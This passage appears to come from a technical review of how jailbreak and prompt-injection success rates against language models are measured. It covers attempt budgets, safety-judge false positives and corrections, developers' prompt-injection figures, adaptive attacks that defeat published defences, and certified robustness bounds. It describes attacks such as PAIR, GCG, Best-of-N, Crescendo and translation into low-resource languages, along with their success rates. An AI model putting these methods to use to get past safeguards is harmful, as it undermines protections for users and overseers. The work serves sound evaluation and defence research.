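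Their experiment ran four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which spreads a request over several turns) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The requests came from JailbreakBench, and two sizes of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the responses. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

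This result is mostly about the judge, although Monteuuis and colleagues present the problem as one of jailbreak prompts that work only some of the time. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the drop disappeared, and they conclude that the judge's randomness caused all of it. Crescendo's ten-verdict rate was 32% at a judge temperature of 1 and 86% at 0. The verdict failed to recur, but the model's responses may have been equally harmful throughout.

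They call the one-verdict rate inflated, but the ten-verdict rate can be too low. If the judge recognises a truly harmful response 90% of the time and its errors are independent, all ten verdicts are correct with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. A majority of the ten are correct 99.8% of the time.

The size of the experiment is also unclear. The main text mentions ten prompts, but the error bars in the appendix are based on 1,000. If ten is right, five runs per prompt give only 50 results for each combination, and a 12-point drop is a difference of six results.

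A separate part of the study retested each candidate prompt during the search, using a new random seed each time, and required it to succeed repeatedly. Prompts that had to pass ten such checks scored 12 to 30 points higher on the final ten-verdict test than prompts that passed one. An attacker can therefore select for reliable prompts by making more queries.

### Choosing the budget

Whether one success is enough depends on the attacker. Someone who wants instructions for a crime can keep asking until the model provides them, and a hundred earlier refusals don't make the instructions less useful. The right measure for this attacker is the at-least-one rate over the number of tries they can make. Someone who wants to sell a working prompt, or to plant one on a web page that many people's AI agents will each read once, cares more about the chance that a single try succeeds.

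Between these cases are attackers who pay for failure. Suppose a service bans an account with probability $d$ after each failed try. An attacker who keeps going until success or a ban succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)} .$$

If each try has a $p=1\%$ chance of success and a $d=10\%$ chance of getting the attacker banned, the attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before a ban, compared with 98% for 392 tries without bans. The attacker can open new accounts, but the threat model can include the cost of each one.

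Comparing two defences or two attacks requires giving both the same attempt budget, and the choice of budget can change which one looks better. Suppose defence X fails every time on 20% of behaviours and never on the rest, while defence Y fails 10% of the time on every behaviour. After one try, Y looks better, with an expected attack success rate of 10% against X's 20%. After ten independent tries, X looks better, with 20% against Y's 65%.

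The tester must also decide what to count as an attempt. If an attacker runs GCG's 500 steps on a private copy of the model and then sends the real service one request, the budget is either one query or 500 optimisation steps. Queries are the natural unit if the service monitors for suspicious traffic, and computation is if the attacker works offline. A count of tries also means little if the judge sometimes mislabels harmless responses as harmful, because every extra try adds another chance of a false success.

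### Reporting a curve

A plot of ASR against the number of tries avoids having to choose one budget for every reader. The tester collects $n$ responses for each behaviour and counts the successes, $c$. For any $K$ up to $n$, the estimated chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

For each behaviour, the estimated success rate after $K$ tries is the chance that $K$ responses drawn at random from the $n$ collected include at least one success. With one success in 50 responses, the estimate for ten tries is 20%. Averaging these estimates over behaviours gives the curve of attack success rate against $K$.

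An evaluator can save queries by stopping at the first success and recording which try it was. The ASR at $K$ is then the share of behaviours broken within the first $K$ tries, much as the robustness curves for image classifiers were computed from the smallest successful change to each image. However, this method doesn't show whether a success would recur.

Either way, the curve ends at the largest attempt budget the tester used. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* tries to extend it. According to Monteuuis and colleagues, the method assumes that the values of $p_b$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and can predict the ASR at 1,000 tries from 100 samples. The prediction depends on how well the Beta distribution fits the behaviours with very small $p_b$, about which a small sample gives the least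 information.

### Attempt counts in developers' system cards

Some AI developers now report success rates at several attempt budgets for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The attacker succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

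Rival models had much higher rates within the same 15 attempts, at 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison itself, but the benchmark comes from Gray Swan, a security firm. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported in the card.

Results for two older models cover larger attempt budgets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from Gray Swan had a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat quotes a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with extra safeguards. The last column below is calculated from the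 one-attempt rate, assuming that every test scenario is equally easy to break.

| Model | 1 attempt | Largest budget | If all scenarios were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% (15 attempts) | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3% |

The measured rate is below the calculated one in every row, as expected if some scenarios are much harder than others. The gap is widest for Opus 4.5, where all 100 attempts failed in 37% of scenarios and the equal-difficulty formula predicts less than 1%.

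The Opus 4.5 figures also show that extrapolating from two points on the curve can be inaccurate. A Beta distribution fitted to the success rates for one and ten attempts predicts roughly 85% for 100 attempts, 22 points above the measured rate. This isn't a fair test of the published method, which uses many samples for each behaviour.

A success rate of zero also applies only up to the number of attempts tested. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. If a scenario had a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt, 200 failures in a row would still happen 13% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 129 extends to about 3%, and it doesn't account for an attacker who makes more attempts.

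OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 instead gives averages per attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol's average was 3.77% for instructions hidden in material from tools. If attempts were independent, Sol's rate after 15 attempts could be anywhere from 3.77% to 44%, so the average can't be used to compare Sol with another model at that budget. Comparing it with Opus 5's 2.0% would set a per-attack average against a 15-attempt total.

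Matching the number of attempts doesn't make attackers equally strong, either. Opus 4.8's one-attempt rate was 0.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark, but VentureBeat reports a one-attempt rate of 7.03% in a coding environment, where Gray Swan's automated attacker adapted to the model. Additional safeguards lowered the coding rate to 2.09%, still about four times the benchmark rate.

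## When the judge is wrong

All these success rates depend on the judge, but best-of-all counting is especially sensitive to its mistakes. One false positive in a behaviour's row of the success matrix marks that behaviour as broken, even if the judge is right about every other response. The measured rate may then no longer be a lower bound (see the first section).

### How false positives add up

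Suppose a defence never fails, so all its responses are harmless, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of them as harmful. If these errors are independent, a behaviour with $K$ responses gets at least one false positive with probability $1-0.98^K$. The measured ASR is then 2% with one response per behaviour, 18% with ten and 87% with a hundred.

Judge errors inflate single-attack rates much less than they inflate the best-of-all ASR. Suppose the ten responses come from ten attacks, each tried once on 40 behaviours, and each attack has an average ASR of 2%. The best-of-all ASR then averages 18%, while the strongest-single-attack rate averages about 6%, which is above 2% because the tester picks the attack with the most errors.

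Larger attempt budgets need a more accurate judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 1% error rate gives a false ASR of 39.5% after 50 responses. The Best-of-N attack can make 10,000 tries per behaviour, and at that budget a judge that mistakes one refusal in 5,000 for a successful attack would produce an ASR of 86% against a perfect defence.

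Commonly used judges make more errors than this. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four of them on 100 responses, half of which human annotators had labelled harmful. Another model then rewrote each response as a story, and a human annotator gave each rewrite the same label as the original.

| Judge | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Flagged, as stories | Missed, as stories |
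|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 12% | 14% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 4% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 18% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 6% | 12% |

With a false-positive rate of 12%, ten responses per behaviour would give a false ASR of 72%. The false ASR is probably lower in real tests, because most harmless responses from a well-defended model are plain refusals, which should be easier to classify than these examples. Each percentage in the table comes from only 50 responses, so a single response changes it by two points.

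A judge's *precision*, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, also depends on how often the model produces harmful responses. Suppose a judge flags every harmful response and 2% of harmless ones. Its precision is 93% when 20% of responses are harmful, but falls to 34% when only 1% are. The judge's positive verdicts are therefore least reliable for the strongest defences, and precision measured on a weakly defended model is a poor guide to precision on a strongly defended one.

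### Missed successes

False negatives lower the measured ASR, which leaves the lower bound valid, and extra tries tend to reduce the error. If a judge misses each real success independently with probability $m$, a behaviour with $R$ real successes is wrongly counted as unbroken with probability $m^R$. For $m=30\%$, that probability is 30% with one real success and 2.7% with three. False positives, however, accumulate as the number of tries grows.

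But false negatives may not be independent. If an attack frames every request as fiction, all the responses it produces may read like stories, and a judge that misses one may miss the rest. Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text before and after each response, and WildGuard then missed every harmful one. A model that routinely surrounded its harmful answers with harmless text could look safe under that judge however many attacks the tester ran.

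Some kinds of judge overcount harmful responses, and others undercount them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 human-labelled responses to compare a classifier trained for the task with three general chat models. The classifier caught 97.4% of harmful responses, but its precision was 83.5%. The chat models had higher precision but missed more of the harmful responses.

### Human labels for flagged responses

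Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested judges on the output of attacks. They ran GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and GCG-REINFORCE (a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search) on 100 HarmBench behaviours, and also sampled responses to the unaltered requests. The victim models were Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. People rated how fully each response complied, from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Instructions that would fail in practice could therefore still count as harmful.

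The raters saw only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labelling the others would have used up the budget on refusals. The labels can therefore be used to estimate StrongREJECT's precision, but not how many real successes it missed or what share of all harmless responses it flagged.

The paper's label counts are inconsistent. The abstract gives 6,642 labels, which matches the 2,370 that the researchers made themselves plus the 4,272 they got through a labelling service, but the introduction gives 6,442. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These counts add up to 6,642, but 1,437 is 21.6% of that, so the percentages are probably swapped. The paper's remark that higher harm ratings had fewer samples supports this. If they are swapped, nearly four in five of the flagged responses were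 harmless, which doesn't fit the paper's description of the set as "relatively balanced".

Schwinn and colleagues tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) on 2,746 of these responses. They used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each attack and model, so guessing would be right half the time. On responses to unaltered requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27B.

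A different threshold would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% for GCG-REINFORCE to 64% for GCG, compared with 50% for random scoring.

The comparison with a coin flip applies only to responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. StrongREJECT had misclassified every harmless response in this set, so these were probably hard for the other judges too. Accuracy over all responses, including plain refusals, would presumably be much higher. But the best-of-all ASR depends on the flagged responses, because a correctly classified refusal never adds a 1 to the matrix.

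Schwinn and colleagues corrected for these errors by multiplying each attack's ASR by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest.

### Correcting for several positives

Multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision is appropriate when each behaviour has a single flagged response, as happens when the tester stops at the first success. With several flagged responses per behaviour, this lowers the rate too much, because only one of them has to be a real success for the attack to count.

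Let $p$ be the precision and $K_b$ the number of flagged responses for behaviour $b$. If each verdict is independently correct with probability $p$, all of them are false with probability $(1-p)^{K_b}$. The chance of at least one real success is therefore $1-(1-p)^{K_b}$, and the corrected ASR is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_b\bigl[1-(1-p)^{K_b}\bigr].$$

In the ten-behaviour example from the first section, four behaviours have one success, two have two successes and four have none. If the judge's precision is 60%, a behaviour with one success counts as 0.6 and a behaviour with two counts as 0.84. The corrected ASR is $(4\times0.6+2\times0.84)/10$, or 41%. The uncorrected ASR is 60%, and multiplying it by the precision gives 36%.

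*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applies this formula with a separate precision for each combination of attack and model. One person labelled up to 100 flagged responses per combination, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The correction lowered the ASR most for Circuit Breaker, a defence that makes the model produce incoherent text when it starts to answer a harmful request. This is what we would expect if precision is lower on stronger defences.

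The paper also points out that the formula gives too low a figure on average when $p$ is an estimate. Suppose the true precision is 50% and a behaviour has four flagged responses, so the correct value is 93.8%. If the tester is equally likely to estimate the precision as 40% or 60%, the formula gives 87.0% or 97.4%, which average 92.2%. The correction also ignores harmful responses that the judge didn't flag.

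The corrected figure is still not a guaranteed lower bound, because judges can make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, two behaviours might have five flagged responses each, all of them real successes for one behaviour and false positives for the other, perhaps because the judge reacts to a word in the request. The precision is 50%, so the formula gives each behaviour a 97% chance of having a real success. The corrected ASR is therefore 97%, but the true figure is 50%.

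Small errors in $p$ also matter when there are many flagged responses. If a person checks 100 flagged responses and finds none of them harmful, the Wilson interval for the precision still extends from zero to 3.7%. With 50 flagged responses per behaviour, that interval gives a corrected ASR anywhere from 0% to 85%, so the labels hardly constrain it.

### When repeated sampling holds up

If most behaviours have several flagged responses, judge error may distort results less under repeated sampling than with a single response. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, which tested five attacks on four models. Two people labelled 400 responses that the judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. Its precision was 59% for tests with a single response and 54% for behaviours where it had flagged only one of many responses,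 the cases most at risk of being false positives.

The table gives the reported and corrected ASRs for four of the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | 1 response, reported | 1 response, corrected | 50 responses, reported | 50 responses, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 71% | 57% | 96% | 95% |
| GCG-REINFORCE | 37% | 29% | 68% | 66% |
| GCG | 32% | 25% | 65% | 62% |
| PAIR | 12% | 9% | 36% | 34% |

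The correction removes about a fifth of the successes measured with one response, but lowers the success rates measured with 50 responses by only one to three percentage points. Beyer and colleagues explain that most runs with repeated sampling contained several harmful responses, so whether a behaviour counted as a success rarely depended on one verdict from the judge.

However, the corrected figures don't match the correction described in the paper. Beyer and colleagues write that they multiplied the one-response rates by a precision of 59%, but the published figures fit a factor of about 79%. With 59%, GCG's one-response rate would fall from 32% to 19%, and the gain from repeated sampling would look even larger. In another cell of the full table, the ASR rises from 3% to 4% after correction, which is impossible because the method only removes successes.

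The 50-response figures also rely on the independence assumption. Beyer and colleagues call these figures a conservative lower bound because they leave out false negatives, but repeated errors on the same behaviour could make them too high. Labelling several responses from each behaviour would test the assumption.

Schwinn and colleagues used the same judge and threshold, but their counts imply a precision of about 22%. One possible reason is that they included Best-of-N, which makes thousands of tries per behaviour and so gives the judge many chances to err. Their sample also wasn't designed to estimate a single precision for all attacks. The next table shows how much the difference matters under the independence formula.

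| Precision | 1 flagged response | 3 flagged responses | 10 flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 54% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 22% | 22% | 53% | 92% |

A behaviour with ten flagged responses out of 50 is probably broken at either precision if the errors are independent, but one with a single flagged response out of 10,000 probably isn't if the precision is 22%. The results for Best-of-N and for 50-fold sampling are therefore compatible, because the reliability of each depends on how many responses are flagged per behaviour and how many of those flags are correct.

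### The same attacks under different judges

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, another public collection, and compared three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a fine-tuned classifier. The third is Qwen3-30B, following StrongREJECT's written instructions to assess whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

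One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. Over the 150 combinations of request and model, it succeeded 144 times (96.0%) according to keyword matching, 94 times (62.7%) according to the classifier and four times (2.7%) according to Qwen3. It ranked first among the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. When the researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses, they found that 31 only translated the request into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help anyone carry out the request.

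Qwen3 wasn't always the strictest judge. DeepInception, which hides the request in a science-fiction story, never succeeded according to the classifier but succeeded in 56 of 150 cases according to Qwen3. This disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, and the two may be measuring different things. A tester has to decide whether success means that the model didn't refuse, that it tried to comply, or that it gave useful help.

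The separate rates bound the best-of-all ASR under each judge. For Llama 2, it would be at least 92% with keyword matching, at least 60% with the classifier, and between 30% and 80% with Qwen3. A reader who knew only the list of attacks couldn't tell whether the suite had broken a third of the behaviours or nearly all of them.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. Keyword matching counted at least one response as a success for 100% of requests, the classifier for 80% and Qwen3 for 50%. In the main test, which used a single response to each unchanged request, the success rate was 0% under all three judges. Some of the outputs that keyword matching accepted were incoherent text containing words from the request.

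An informal manual check found a success rate of about 42%, close to Qwen3's figure, which suggests that resampling alone broke many of the behaviours. But the check used one author's subjective criteria, and nobody had validated Qwen3 as a judge for these responses. Qwen3 also rewrote the requests for the persuasion attack, PAP, and then judged the attack successful on all 50 of Vicuna's behaviours. Its judgments might be biased towards prompts it wrote, or the attack might work well on Vicuna. An independent judge would help to distinguish between these explanations.

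### What an evaluator can do

The most direct remedy is to read at least one flagged response for every behaviour that counts as broken. If the reader confirms that the response is harmful, the judge's other verdicts on that behaviour no longer matter. If it is harmless, the reader can try the next flagged response or count the behaviour as unbroken. Either choice keeps the lower bound valid, as long as the reader is right. This takes little reading when a defence is strong. MixAT's best-of-all ASR of 15%, for example, came from only six broken behaviours. If the judge's errors are independent, a reader would need about two flagged responses to find a real success when the judge's precision is 54%, and about five when it is 22%.

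Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses instead of stopping at the first. AutoAttack can safely drop an image once an attack has broken it, because checking a label is easy. With an unreliable judge, a false positive can end the search before a later attack succeeds. If a person then rejects the false positive, the behaviour looks safe only because the test stopped too early.

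A tester who can't check by hand can require several positives before counting a behaviour as broken, but the number required has to grow with the attempt budget. For a perfect defence and a judge with a 2% false-positive rate, requiring two positives out of ten responses lowers the false ASR from 18% to 1.6%. With 100 responses, requiring two positives still gives a false ASR of 60%, and requiring five gives about 5%. The stricter rule also discards behaviours with only one or two real successes, and it doesn't help if the judge repeats the same mistake.

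Asking the same judge again has a similar limit. Under the ten-verdict rule described in the previous section, Monteuuis and colleagues count a response as harmful if it passes every check. This filters out errors that vary from call to call, but a judge that always misreads a certain kind of response will pass it ten times. Different judges can also make the same mistakes. When Schwinn and colleagues selected responses that three of their four judges had got wrong, one remaining judge was right only 17% of the time. On some behaviours, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

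Schwinn and colleagues also propose testing on behaviours that are easier to judge. Keeping 41 of the 100 behaviours raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline that the paper reports as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Since they chose the 41 because the judges were accurate on them, the improvement may be smaller on new responses. The shorter list also leaves out the harms that are hardest for judges to recognise.

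If an attack uses a judge to guide its search, a different judge should count the final successes. *All you need to break LLMs* trained a version of the Inpainting attack on StrongREJECT's scores. Against Circuit Breaker, the trained version succeeded on 72% of new behaviours and the original on 25% when StrongREJECT was the judge. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the rates were 60% and 50%, so the lead shrank from 47 points to 10.

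Finally, testers should report the judge's errors separately for each attack and model, with the number of human labels behind each figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction that uses both kinds of error. If $\hat q$ is the share of cases that the judge calls positive, the corrected share is

$$\frac{\hat q+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1},$$

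where sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of failures that it correctly passes over. This works for single responses, but a best-of-all ASR needs the error rates for whole rows. A judge with 98% specificity on single responses has only $0.98^{10}$, or 82%, on rows of ten. For the perfect defence with a measured ASR of 18%, using 98% in the formula lowers the figure only to about 17%, even if the judge misses nothing. Using 82% correctly brings it down to zero.

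The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that its variance grows with the inverse square of its denominator. For a judge no better than a coin flip, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. The paper also distinguishes between calibrating a judge once for all models and calibrating it for each model separately. A shared calibration needs fewer labels, but it can favour one defence over another if the judge's error rates differ between them, as they did between the models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-27B.

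## How far a fixed suite can fall short

A perfect judge would make every entry in the success matrix correct, but the zeros would still depend on which attacks the tester ran. A best-of-all ASR of 5% means none of those attacks succeeded on 95% of behaviours. Other attacks that the threat model allows might succeed on many of those behaviours, and testing more behaviours with the same suite doesn't reveal how many.

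### Attacks are chosen, not sampled

The Wilson interval treats the behaviours as a random sample from a larger pool, but testers don't choose attacks at random. They pick ones that are well known, have working code and fit the budget, so no confidence interval covers the attacks they left out. If every attack in a suite failed on all 10,000 behaviours tested, the interval's upper limit would be 0.04%, but that limit would apply only to that suite.

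Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it.

A flattening coverage curve does not prove that a defence is strong either. The curve flattens when the last few attacks break no new behaviours, which can happen because no other attack would break any or because the attacks tried are too similar. In the ten-behaviour example from the first section, ten near-copies of attack A would give a flat curve at 40%, but adding B and C would raise it to 60%.

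In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found a plateau of this kind when they retested a defence that combines several image classifiers trained to give diverse answers. Its developers had run many attacks and reported 48.4% accuracy, but three of the attacks were nearly identical and ran for only ten steps. With 250 larger steps, PGD alone lowered accuracy to 10%, and more steps didn't lower it further. Running it three times per image gave 7%. A different kind of attack then lowered accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a few repeats. A tester who trusted the plateau would have reported 10% accuracy for a defence whose accuracy could be reduced to 0%.

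### Thirteen defences that had passed their own tests

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is complete, uses knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model. Tramèr and colleagues designed such attacks for thirteen defences published at three leading machine-learning conferences. They got past all thirteen, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results.

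The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs for six of them.

| Defence | Original evaluation | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

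Other defences reject suspicious inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly. One had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, but the new attack lowered it to zero and fooled the classifier every time.

Some of these defences made the network less robust. ME-Net's 32% is below the 40% or more that the same network reaches with adversarial training alone, although the original 50% had suggested an improvement. A weak suite can therefore rank two defences in the wrong order.

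Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences before they knew the results and reported on every one. But they wanted a variety of strategies, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't estimate the share of all defences that would fail. The more useful finding is that an adaptive attack can still be weak. Nearly all the original papers had included one, but some had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, and others had made theirs so complicated that it worked badly.

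AutoAttack, an automated suite, had covered four of the thirteen defences and only partly succeeded on two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Xiao's model, whose accuracy AutoAttack had overestimated, uses the first defence in the table. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject altered images.

Tramèr and colleagues state an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. At the extreme, a filter could store every prompt that a fixed, published set of attacks produces and block only those. The best-of-all ASR would be 0%, but an attacker might get every request through by changing a few words.

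The adaptive results are also only upper bounds on robustness. For the last defence in the table, doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by one more point. Tramèr and colleagues take this small drop and the defence's simple design as signs that their result is close to the true robustness. They may be right, but PGD had also stopped improving at 10% accuracy on the ensemble whose accuracy later fell to zero.

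### A zero that became 100%

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on 12 language-model defences whose reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The best-of-all ASR itself can be calculated from results reported by Chen and colleagues. They ran six attacks on 50 AdvBench requests against Llama-3-8B with ICD, a defence that adds examples of refusals to the prompt. All six failed on every request, so the best-of-all ASR was 0%, with a Wilson upper bound of about 7%. These attacks used prompts prepared on the undefended model. When one of them, I²-GCG, searched for prompts against the complete defended system instead, it succeeded on all 50 requests.

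The result was the same for Llama-2-7B with Self-reminder, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt. In both cases, a suite of six attacks gave a valid lower bound on a fully informed attacker's success rate, but the bound was 100 percentage points too low.

The judge uses keyword matching, so it may exaggerate this difference, and some of the 50 responses might be useless to an attacker. The two tests also involve different kinds of attacker. If outsiders can't see the defence or rehearse against it, the 0% could be a better guide to what they would achieve, but it doesn't support a claim about attackers who can.

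A further test shows that an attack can be much weaker when it ignores part of the system. Against Llama-3-8B with a filter for unusual-looking text, a 100-step search succeeded on 88% of requests when it took the filter into account and on 8% when it used the model alone. Increasing the limit to 500 steps raised the 88% to 99.3%.

### Proving a lower bound

Attacks can only lower the upper bound on robustness. A lower bound needs certificates, the proofs described in the first section.

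Chen and colleagues use certificates to study defences that alter the input at random. The I²-GCG attack reduced the other defences they tested to 0% to 2% robustness, which left almost no robustness to certify. Under the same attack, models with randomised defences still refused 62% to 88% of requests. The researchers suspect that these figures are much too high, because randomness can disrupt an attacker's search without removing the inputs that would work.

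The certificate covers a safety detector, which is a language model instructed to decide whether a request is harmful. One version of the defence hides parts of the request at random, and the proof for that version has four steps.

1. The defence makes many copies of the request and masks each token (a word or piece of a word) with probability $\beta$. The detector scores each copy from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the defence flags the request if the average score is at least a threshold $\tau$. Let $p$ be the average for the original harmful request.
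2. Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ tokens. A random mask hides all $d$ positions with probability $\beta^d$. In those copies, the original and altered requests look identical, so the detector gives them the same score.
3. The other copies make up a share $1-\beta^d$ of the total. Since no score exceeds 1, they contribute at most $1-\beta^d$ to $p$. The copies that hide the change must therefore contribute at least $p-(1-\beta^d)$.
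4. The altered request gets this same contribution from the copies that hide the change. The remaining copies can't reduce it, because no score is below 0.

The average score of the altered request is therefore at least

$$p-(1-\beta^d).$$

If this is no lower than $\tau$, replacing any $d$ tokens will not get the request past the detector. The argument doesn't depend on which tokens the attacker chooses or how they find them, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

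For example, let $\beta=0.25$ and $p=0.95$. If the attacker replaces two tokens, the average is at least $0.95-0.9375=0.0125$. If the attacker replaces three, the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

Chen and colleagues derive the bound by solving a knapsack problem. They consider the least helpful detector that would still average $p$ on the original request. This detector puts as much of its score as possible on copies where the attacker's changes are visible. It is consistent with everything the tester knows, so $p$ alone can't support a better bound. The same method gives a more complicated formula for a second version of the defence, which replaces tokens at random instead of masking them.

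The tester has to estimate $p$. Chen and colleagues use a million random copies per request and put the lower end of a 99% confidence interval into the formula. Each certificate therefore has up to a 1% chance of relying on too high a value of $p$.

### How far apart the two bounds are

The attacks and the certificates measure different things, as this table shows for the masking defence.

| Test | System | Change allowed | Result |
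|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | Llama-3-8B chatbot | 20 added tokens | 80% of requests still refused |
| Certificate | GPT-4o detector | Replacing tokens anywhere | 2.00 tokens on average |
| Certificate | Llama-3-8B detector | Replacing tokens after the first ten, including added padding | 6.57 tokens on average |

Random replacement gives similar certificates of 2.02 and 6.41 tokens. A number of tokens can't be subtracted from a percentage of refusals, and a detector is only one part of a chatbot. But the formula shows what masking could guarantee against a 20-token change.

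The chatbot test used $\beta=0.25$, and all the certificates used $\tau=0.000046$. Even if the detector scored every masked copy of the original request as 1, the formula could certify at most seven replaced tokens, because $0.25^7$ (0.000061) is above $\tau$ and $0.25^8$ (0.000015) is below it. At 20 tokens, the proven lower bound on robustness is therefore 0%, while the attack gives an upper bound of 80%, and the true value could be anywhere between them. For the digit classifier in the AutoAttack tests, the two bounds were less than a point apart, because both measured accuracy for the same model under the same permitted changes.

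Chen and colleagues expect the true robustness at 20 tokens to be low. They argue that an attacker could add a sentence asking the model to refuse and explain the danger, which might make the detector classify the request as safe. This example is debatable because the changed request may be harmless, in which case the detector would be right. The attack results don't show whether the true robustness is low.

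The certificates also depend on a very low threshold. With $\tau=0.000046$, the defence flags a request if about one masked copy in 22,000 gets the top score, even if the rest get zero. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average certified change to zero tokens in the configurations tested. Chen and colleagues set the low threshold using harmless prompts, but have no independent estimate of how often it would flag harmless requests in general.

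### Why certificates cover so few changes

The chance that masking hides every changed token falls exponentially with the number of changes. A higher $\beta$ slows this fall, but it also hides more of the evidence that the request is harmful. At $\beta=1$, the table for suffix attacks lists an infinite certified radius because the masks hide everything after the first ten tokens, including both the attacker's suffix and the rest of the request.

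The meaning of a request also limits how large a certificate can be, because replacing one or two important words can make a harmful request harmless, and a good detector should then change its answer. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker could replace before the request could become harmless. The average for the AdvBench requests was 2.12, so the GPT-4o certificate of 2.00 is close to this limit. When they repeated each request five times, their estimate rose to 14.60 tokens, but the masking certificate for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.84, just under the formula's maximum of seven.

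Attackers don't have to keep within either limit. PAIR and PAP rewrite whole requests, and translation can change every token. The certificates cover only replacements, so they don't generally apply to insertions or deletions. Suppose a request has 15 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,257. An attacker can make about 265 billion altered requests by replacing two tokens, and a certificate for two tokens covers all of them. An attacker who instead appends a 20-token suffix has about $10^{94}$ to choose from.

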